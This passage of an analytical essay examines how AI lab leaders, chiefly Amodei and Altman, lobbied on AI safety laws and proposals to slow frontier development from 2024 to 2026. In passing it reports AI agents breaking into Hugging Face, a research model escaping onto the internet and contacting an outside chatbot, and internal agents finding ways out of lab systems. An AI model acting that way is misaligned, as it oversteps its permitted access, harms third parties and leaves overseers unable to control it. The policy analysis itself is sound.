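*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported the bill, calling it the "bare minimum" and pointing out that it had no licensing regime.

The companies' responses varied:

- Google said the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).
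- Meta argued that it would discourage developers from giving their models away as open source, because they might have to answer for whatever other people did with them. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's complaint that the bill demanded compliance with "standards that don't exist".
- The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that it would hinder investment and weaken America's lead.
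- Musk called it "a tough call" but said California "should probably pass" the bill, as Fortune (2024) reported. The law would presumably have covered xAI's larger models, so his support was worth more than his signature on the pause letter.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21. It argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies understand better than a state does, and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. It said it supported federal regulation and listed three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. As OpenAI described them, none would have restricted a developer. One would have backed the government's AI Safety Institute, another would have given researchers access to computing resources, and the third would have paid for AI education.

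OpenAI also warned that SB 1047 would "slow the pace of innovation". A company that wanted every lab to slow down might have counted this in the bill's favor. Google, Meta and Anthropic are also based in California, which weakens any reply from OpenAI that slowing one state's labs is not a joint slowdown.

### Anthropic's amendments

In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if lawmakers accepted all of its amendments, and said it might or might not do so if they accepted only some.

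Anthropic mainly objected that California could sue a lab over an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. It wanted each lab to decide what went into its own plan. The state would step in before a catastrophe only if a lab failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the plan's quality when deciding whether the lab was liable. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might enforce useless ones. When the company first applied its own safety policy to a product, many parts of the policy proved ambiguous.

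Anthropic also asked lawmakers to:

- drop the new state agency that would have overseen frontier models;
- drop a rule that cloud companies identify customers who buy large amounts of computing power;
- protect whistleblowers only when they reported false statements or breaches of a safety plan;
- give labs 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident;
- let a lab keep a few highly secured copies of a dangerous model instead of deleting it.

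Relying on liability makes sense for ordinary accidents but much less for catastrophes, because a court can't take more from a company than it has, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Suppose a lab worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the lab's own expected loss is only $500 million.

According to the Assembly committee, the rule about cloud customers would have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down resources that someone was using to train an advanced model. Inspectors enforcing a cap on training would want much the same records and the same ability to shut down computing resources. Anthropic said the rule duplicated federal requirements, which may be right, but a company preparing for a joint slowdown had a reason to want it kept.

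By August lawmakers had dropped the planned agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, sent the same day as OpenAI's, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of this. He also predicted serious misuse of AI in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time (Anthropic, 2024). He could have asked Newsom plainly to sign on those grounds, but he didn't. He told the governor that companies like his could manage the compliance burden, which undercut the claims of the bill's opponents.

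Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, and that the bill applied regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. His veto message doesn't mention the companies' letters, so it doesn't show how much they influenced his decision.

### A ban on state laws, and three states that passed them

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to relieve AI companies of state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The House then passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta and other large companies were pressing for this moratorium. Amodei opposed it in a New York Times essay and called for a national transparency standard. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the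 moratorium from the bill.

OpenAI's request is hard to reconcile with its letter about SB 1047. In 2024 it wanted federal rules instead of California's. Seven months later it asked for relief from state laws without a binding federal law to replace them.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was mainly about disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, that Anthropic helped pass it. While the bill was before the legislature, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom without naming the bill. He asked California to treat a lab as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European code imposes real duties, but a lab and a friendly agency could agree on almost anything.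 In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) said that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety".

Newsom signed SB 53 that September. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, writes that New York adopted much the same approach as California and Illinois added independent audits. Amodei says Anthropic supported all three laws. Lehane says OpenAI did too, but doesn't say when its support began.

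The companies gave up fairly little by supporting these laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before any state required one. The laws are still useful because a lab can drop a voluntary framework or mislead the public about it, and some competitors had no framework.

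### OpenAI's summer of 2026

In early June, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a stronger federal center for testing models and a federal framework based on the new state laws. Khan (2026) noted that it came out the day after a White House executive order on AI, when the federal government was looking for an approach.

In July Lehane was still warning states against "policy creep" and telling them to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked California to add rules to SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported. It wanted labs to notify an organization if their models broke through its security without permission and got into its protected systems or data.

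On September 9, OpenAI endorsed several more California bills, which had passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with the state and follow accepted standards, according to an analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill covers audits that other state laws require and doesn't require any lab to be audited. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

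The same day, Lehane called for mandatory national regulation and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He wanted common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports, and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* also lists evaluation gates that a model would have to pass before deployment, which could delay a release.

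Lehane wanted standards for when development should slow or stop, but his list for Congress didn't include them, and he didn't explain what would happen to a lab that ignored them.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) pointed out. A company about to go public has commercial reasons to want one predictable national law and to look responsible after an accident. OpenAI may also have been alarmed by what its agents had done, and the timing fits both explanations.

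### Amodei's proposal to let the government block a release

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers would have to let qualified outsiders test their models, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. The proposal fit the timeline he gave in 2024, when he wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. He conceded that policy was by then at least a year behind the technology.

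Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published with the essay. The framework would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. At least one independent evaluator would examine each company's models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

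If an evaluator, or the company's own assessment, found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models. In extreme cases it could restrict models already on the market. Anthropic suggested several ways to keep the agency from abusing this power, such as requiring it to go to court, or letting it act only on assessment findings and not on its own judgment. The second limit would depend heavily on the evaluators. Anthropic acknowledged that companies might seek out lenient ones, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best at random.

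A power to block releases could change the incentives to race. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a lab scores 5 for racing while the others pace and 4 for pacing with them. Suppose a lab that races scores only 1 if the government blocks its hastily built model. If the chance of a block is above 25%, the lab's expected score from racing alone is below 4, so it does better by pacing as long as its rivals do.

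A ban on sales works only if the lab needs to sell the model. If the model's main use is to help design the next one, the lab still gets most of the benefit. Anthropic's framework would require labs to report on riskier models that they use internally, but it's unclear whether the agency could forbid that use, and none of the framework's remedies stops training. The late text of SB 1047 seems to have been stricter on this point.

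| Law or proposal | Strongest thing it binds | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Release, and some internal use | Opposed | Asked for amendments, then said benefits "likely" outweighed costs | Google and Meta opposed; Musk in favor |
| European code of practice (2025) | Testing | Signed | Signed | Google signed; xAI signed one chapter; Meta refused |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | The states | Had asked for relief from state rules | Opposed | Google and Meta reportedly lobbied for it |
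| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 (2025–26) | Disclosure; audits in Illinois | Says it supported all three | Says it supported all three | Leading the Future campaigned against a RAISE sponsor |
| SB 813, AB 1405 (2026) | Assessors and auditors | Endorsed in September | Had proposed licensing evaluators | Bills by California legislators |
| Federal proposals (June and September 2026) | Testing (OpenAI); release (Anthropic) | Proposed mandatory national rules | Proposed a power to block releases | Hassabis proposed an industry-funded review body |

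### None of these laws limits the pace of all labs

The early version of SB 1047 came closest to requiring a pause, because a lab that couldn't show a planned model was safe would have had to wait. A separate bill, proposed by the politicians Sanders and Casar rather than by a lab, would ban superintelligence outright.

Amodei's June essay supports two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, that would tighten controls on chip exports. Export controls are meant to slow Chinese labs and do not limit how fast American labs can go, so he was asking Congress to slow only foreign competitors. This fits the wish he expressed at Davos to have China out of the competition first.

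Anthropic endorsed a slowdown in principle, but the detailed legislative proposal it published the same month had no mechanism for slowing down. Amodei explains the omission by saying that policies should address the dangers emerging now. He thinks stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He says that transparency laws and export controls were not enough in earlier years but "felt like all that was possible."

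That is a fair account of 2024 and 2025, when even SB 1047 failed. It is less convincing for June 2026, when he was already proposing ideas that, according to Axios, went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. He could have added a procedure for slowing all the labs together and left the decision about what would trigger it for later.

Some of what both companies proposed would still help, because a law limiting automated research would need a way to measure it, and both wanted it measured.

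### Campaign money

A company can support a law in public while its executives or investors pay to defeat the legislators who write such laws. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It wanted a light national framework in place of state laws. Its first target for the November 2026 midterms was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups to back state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

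In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. On these figures, the opposing group, Leading the Future, started with at least five times that amount. In his June essay, Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's policy proposals.

Brockman gave his own money, so his donation doesn't prove that OpenAI opposed the RAISE Act. But the collective-action defense is about leaders as well as companies, and he is one of the leaders who later asked for limits on the industry. If he already wanted binding limits in 2025, his donation worked against what he wanted. He may have changed his mind since, or objected only to states writing the rules.

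Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is better evidence of effort than its letters, because the gift cost the company money and made it enemies in a hostile administration. But the group campaigned mainly for transparency and export controls, so even this money didn't go toward a joint slowdown.

### Capture or obstruction

Critics accuse the labs of regulatory capture, meaning that they ask for strict rules to shut out competitors. Critics also accuse them of obstruction, a nearly opposite charge, for talking about strict rules while working to prevent them.

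Scott Alexander rejects the first charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. If fear of AI were a corporate plot, people with no stake in the corporations shouldn't share it. He also shows that Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei spoke publicly about getting AI organizations to cooperate and hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of labs. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would win.

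This is good evidence that Amodei's fear is real. It doesn't show that the laws he proposes are fair to his competitors, because a sincere person can still overestimate how often the public interest and his company's interest coincide.

The laws' thresholds mostly count against the capture theory. Both SB 1047 and Anthropic's framework would have exempted small developers, giving a start-up more freedom than Anthropic. Companies just above the thresholds have the most to fear. If compliance cost every covered company $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.1% for one with $50 billion.

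Meta's complaint about SB 1047 was stronger. A lab that has given its model away can't watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. Rules that hold developers responsible for misuse thus burden open-source developers more than Anthropic and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to closed models. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a dangerous model that nobody can recall is harder to make safe. OpenAI has at least said that safety rules for frontier models shouldn't become a way of regulating open models in general.

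Obstruction fits the record of 2024 and 2025 better. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the one bill that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Their stated reasons deserve some weight, because Newsom also had doubts about Wiener's drafting, and Congress is the better place for rules on national security. But a company that opposes a state law because it wants a federal one should push for a binding federal law, and OpenAI did little of that until 2026. Anthropic was less obstructive. It weakened the bill and then said, with reservations, that the result was probably worth having.

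It would also be strange for a leading lab to request a power to block releases if it only wanted to keep others out, because the leading lab will usually be the first to build a model that fails the tests, and so the first to lose sales. A cynic could answer that Anthropic expects to do better on safety tests than its rivals. If it is right, the law would reward the kind of competition that the influence premise requires.

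## September to December 2026: what followed when rival leaders agreed to slow down

The law that Amodei proposed in June 2026 had no mechanism for slowing all the labs together. On Saturday, September 12, he asked for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and by that night several of his rivals had publicly agreed with him. AI leaders had been saying since 2023 that they would slow down on some condition, usually that others did too. Since rivals were now agreeing to that, what the leaders did next is evidence of what they had meant.

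### What Anthropic would do alone

Amodei gave two reasons for asking now. The first, he said, was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

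His plan had three steps. First, each lab would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Admitting evaluators doesn't slow a lab down by itself, but it matters because evaluators could tell rivals whether the lab was keeping to a limit. Every part of the plan that would slow AI depends on other people, as we'd expect from someone who thinks he is in a collective-action problem.

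Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, but he also wrote that labs "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His argument implies that the labs could start before Congress acted.

Anthropic's CEO described four levels of agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express. He thought governments were unlikely to agree on a global pause, TechRadar reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

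### Agreement without a number

Altman replied the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to admit evaluators as well, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). This was fast conditional cooperation, since one lab made a commitment and its main rival matched it within hours. But the step Altman matched, admitting evaluators, was the one that does not slow development.

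Musk qualified his statement that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would not address Amodei's main worry, because a lab that withholds a powerful model can still use it to build the next one, and outsiders find out later what it can do.

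The New Indian Express column also reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company each called Trump and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three labs. If the story is accurate, Musk helped block one form of coordination a month before he endorsed another. He may have thought the plan unfair, but he doesn't seem to have proposed an alternative.

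Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026) and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* both include Hassabis among those who agreed that weekend, though not every report did. He had been more specific at Davos, where he said he would probably advocate a pause if all the other big companies joined.

Zuckerberg didn't agree. On September 15 he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was in effect denying the collective-action trap, because a company that can hold back a dangerous model on its own doesn't need its rivals' agreement. His refusal also made a joint slowdown harder for everyone else. In the earlier payoff tables, a pacing lab does badly if even one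 rival races, though that matters less if the rival is well behind.

None of the leaders who agreed said how much slower they wanted to go. "Pacing" could mean slowing by a tenth, which would stretch a year's progress to about thirteen months, or halving the speed, which would stretch it to two years. Amodei came closest to a number when he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The New Indian Express column concludes that three endorsements in a weekend, none of them naming a rate, required no sacrifice. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed Amodei's plan.

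Sacks objected more bluntly that the two leading labs don't need anyone's permission to slow down. This is a good objection if Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead, as Alberto believed in September. Each could slow down publicly and see whether the other followed, with little antitrust risk.

But their lead may not have been safe. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker is a partisan site, and Google may have trained some of those models before September. Even so, four frontier releases in about five weeks don't look like a slower pace, and they suggest that a slowdown by only two labs would have given Google a chance to catch up.

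Sacks also argued that liability already makes labs pay for misaligned AI. Two chief executives added that customers would abandon agents that misbehaved. The column convincingly counters that the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed a third party, so OpenAI's customers had no particular reason to leave. Lawsuits could cover that kind of harm, but only after it had happened.

### Trump's refusal and a voluntary accord

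Trump rejected the idea within a day. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers, and that he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Altman replied by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" because he wanted both a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China.

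Trump's refusal gave the labs a real excuse for the lack of a law or treaty, but any of them could still name the limit it would accept or give Congress a draft bill.

On September 29, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He called the Accord "morally binding", but the companies signed voluntarily and no court can enforce it.

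The Accord comes close to only the first of the three steps Amodei had proposed seventeen days earlier, embedded evaluators, and he later wrote that it advocated similar steps. A visiting auditor may see very different things from an evaluator who works in the building every day, but both are outsiders checking what a lab tells them. As reported, the Accord contains no limit on speed and no penalty for a company that ignores it.

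Zuckerberg's company signed two weeks after he had played down the need for a slowdown. Nvidia also signed, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed with calls for a slowdown before the essay came out. The agreement probably didn't require a slowdown, since people who oppose one would be unlikely to sign it if it did.

If the labs are in an assurance game, even a voluntary accord could help, provided rivals learn what each auditor finds. They will not learn this if an auditor reports only to the company's own board.

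Voluntary promises can also fail badly under commercial pressure. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

The signatories could fairly reply that Trump wasn't offering anything stronger. Nobody broke a promise that autumn, either. In June Anthropic had said it expected to slow down if the other labs *verifiably* did, and a post on X doesn't verify that a lab has slowed down.

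### Five principles for a law

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, and this time he asked for legislation. He wanted it to do five things:

1. Require a lab to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents.
2. Require testing by government agencies or outsiders they license, and let the government block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
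3. Require every frontier lab to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Impose a waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a lab may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. Allow the blocking of models that reach certain capabilities without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

The proposal goes well beyond Anthropic's June framework, which dealt mainly with keeping dangerous models off the market. Under the November principles, the government could also stop a lab from training a model, and every American frontier lab would have to wait before using a new model to design its successor.

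Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. While humans study the new model, the lab has to do its AI research with older ones, so the loop in which AI improves AI can't speed up as quickly.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, tries to estimate how much time this would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He assumes, generously, that the rule is in force from January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He then expects a 60- to 90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The second delay is presumably longer because the wait sets progress back further once AI is doing most of the research. Both figures are medians of very wide distributions.

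If these estimates are roughly right, the waiting period alone would gain less than six months, and the shorter delay that Amodei wrote about in September was a year. The rest would have to come from an agency lengthening the wait or blocking particular models, so most of the slowdown would depend on decisions by officials who haven't been appointed yet.

Critics from opposite camps attacked the proposal at this point. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the regulators, and that the big labs would end up writing the rules. Amodei does want officials to follow a well-defined administrative process before they block a model, which answers part of the complaint. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected that nobody knows how to reliably predict how dangerous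 a model will become, so the labs would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reported.

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that labs may use for AI research. A cap wouldn't require judging each model's dangers, though inspectors would have to find out what a lab was doing with its chips.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He may be right, because progress could still speed up every year despite a delay of a few months. In that case, "pacing" would mean only that AI progress speeds up less than it otherwise would.

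### Proposals from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed people. Unlike a waiting period, such a cap would let labs go as fast as they liked until they reached it, and would then hold them there. If the cap never moved, it would eventually be stricter than anything Amodei has asked for.

A cap also needs a way to measure the gap, and the proposal from Altman and Brockman includes a perplexity measure. Perplexity normally measures how poorly a language model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely words. Such scores take little computing power to calculate, which is useful in an agreement among companies that don't trust one another. But two models could be equally good at predicting ordinary prose while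 one was much better at breaking into computers, so a low limit on one kind of gap might still allow a more dangerous one.

Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on keeping humans in control. This fits his argument since 2023 that restraint is of little use unless the whole world joins. But such a pact needn't slow anyone down, and a leader who waits for the whole world to join may still wait indefinitely.

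Common Dreams judged Amodei's plan more detailed, and more explicit about limits, than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. By the end of November, the leaders of at least three labs wanted some kind of joint limit, but they had proposed three different ones: a waiting period, a cap on capability and an international pact. They could probably support all three at once, but they hadn't agreed on any of them, so each leader could truthfully say that the others had not accepted his terms.

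### A slower race, not a stop

Amodei's November essay also makes his own version of the collective-action defense much clearer. He called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns competition. It would disappear if every country agreed to stop and could check that the others had, but the other two would remain.

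Amodei says he would go more slowly if everyone else did, whereas the simplest form of the defense is "I would stop if everyone else did". Competition could therefore excuse, at most, how much faster Anthropic builds than he would prefer. It can't be his whole reason for building, and he doesn't claim it is.

Critics would do better to ask why he thinks people can build AI safely, since so much of his case now depends on that belief, which game theory can't support. If the belief is wrong, a somewhat slower race could still end in disaster.

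Unlike most promises in this debate, Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe otherwise doesn't depend on what rivals do. It is slightly at odds with the premise that one lab's withdrawal would achieve nothing, which leaves a lab no obvious reason to withdraw. The best explanation is probably that a careful lab has nothing to contribute if care can't make AI safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong.

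Mowshowitz also repeats Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If Amodei thinks a pause would be bad even then, Mowshowitz wants him to say so, and to say that his other objections are enough without the one about China. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei believes this.

His answer would determine what critics could hold him to. If he said yes, they could fairly ask what he had done to bring about a global pause, and his support for a slowdown would look like a second choice. If he said no, the debate would shift to whether the benefits of AI justify the risk even when nobody else is racing. His two essays are consistent with either answer. In September he put a full pause at the top of his list of possible agreements with China, which suggests he could accept one. In November he called pausing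 undesirable without saying whether he meant a pause that bound everyone.

He may have political reasons to avoid the question. A "yes" could produce headlines about an AI chief who wants to shut down AI, and the administration already distrusts him. But Hassabis answered a similar question at Davos in three words and seems to have suffered little for it.

Rep. Casar and Sen. Sanders want to stop advanced AI development rather than slow it down. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. After Amodei's November essay, Casar said that blog posts were nice but laws were better.

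No head of a frontier lab appears to have backed the bill. That is consistent for Amodei, who opposes a pause. Even a leader who wanted a worldwide halt could object that an American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs. Failing to back the bill is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the defense, in which an American lab head says that only his American rivals keep him from stopping. He should want this bill, or at least explain what he would change in it.

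To address the problem of China, Lifland suggests that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China would allow. Amodei seems to think a domestic slowdown could achieve most of that reduction in risk. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how hard AI safety is.

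### What had become law

By early December, none of the five principles had become federal law, and the Sanders–Casar ban had not passed. California's SB 53 already covered some of what Amodei wanted on risk assessment, and New York and Illinois had similar disclosure laws. No American law set a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one. Rodriguez (2026) wrote that month in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that the system let the companies race ahead and relied on them to slow down if things got dangerous.

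In October, about a month before Amodei's essay, Anthropic's lobbyists promoted a draft federal bill, written by the industry, that would have overridden certain state AI laws and kept the government from blocking a dangerous model unless it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. By contrast, in his November essay Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, and he wanted the government to be able to block models much earlier. He also opposed weakening the existing rules under which people can sue AI companies for harm.

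Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, says this draft is the only federal bill that Anthropic has supported. He must mean bills that regulate the labs, since Amodei has backed several on chip exports. Bullock takes Anthropic's explanation to be that the draft was a mistake, and he doesn't believe it. He also says the company's whole lobbying record fits a wish to race with as little oversight as possible. That is too strong, because Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state laws and helped pass SB 53. But the October draft is serious evidence against the effort premise, because it came after Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down and would have made a binding slowdown harder to impose.

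Amodei has since promised to make passing as much of the five principles as possible "one of my top priorities". Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, but says he would love to be wrong. He proposes that somebody write the bill Amodei described, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

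## What the labs gave up on their own, and how rivals responded

Labs can slow down without legislation, and OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work between August and November 2026. Giving up time or sales is better evidence of what a leader wants than writing an essay. These episodes also test the premise that it is futile for one lab to pause alone. If that premise is right, rivals should have kept going during each pause and left the world no safer.

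### Promises with an exit

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that the company would test each model for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and would not release one that was too risky until it had adequate protections. Anthropic also pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Other leading labs then published similar policies, which is good evidence that rivals copy a careful lab when doing so requires little sacrifice.

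Anthropic weakened its safety policy in stages. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus under third-level protections, without the detailed warning signs for the fourth level that it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company added that its current policy described in general terms which abilities would require the fourth level.

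Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic was easing its restrictions to avoid slowing development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This makes the futility premise company policy. The policy has some logic, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a pause by a lab that is level with its rival does not reduce the danger. But Amodei says the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, Anthropic has promised to pause only in a situation that hardly ever arises.

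OpenAI's 2025 exit clause lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. A defender could call this deterrence, since a rival gains less by skimping on safeguards if OpenAI will do the same. But if OpenAI used the clause, the public would face two careless labs instead of one. With both policies in force, one reckless company near the frontier could lead Anthropic and OpenAI to loosen their rules together.

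OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. In the summer and fall of 2026 it held work back several times while its rivals kept releasing models.

### Pauses after something went wrong

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. A Bulgarian newspaper report, Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in. Rodriguez instead says OpenAI paused its largest run because its new model, Astra, had proved extremely good at hacking. The break-in and Astra's hacking ability probably both played a part.

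According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that even with the extra time, they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released the model anyway.

On September 20, an OpenAI research model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its systems, and they found several. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and will do so until it trusts its safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

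OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, cited this pause as a safety decision the company had made "at a real competitive cost", but did not mention the escape that prompted the pause.

A pause forced by an accident is weak evidence that a leader wants to slow AI down, because a chemical company would also shut a leaking plant, if only for fear of lawsuits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California did sue OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said 80 incidents showed a loss of control.

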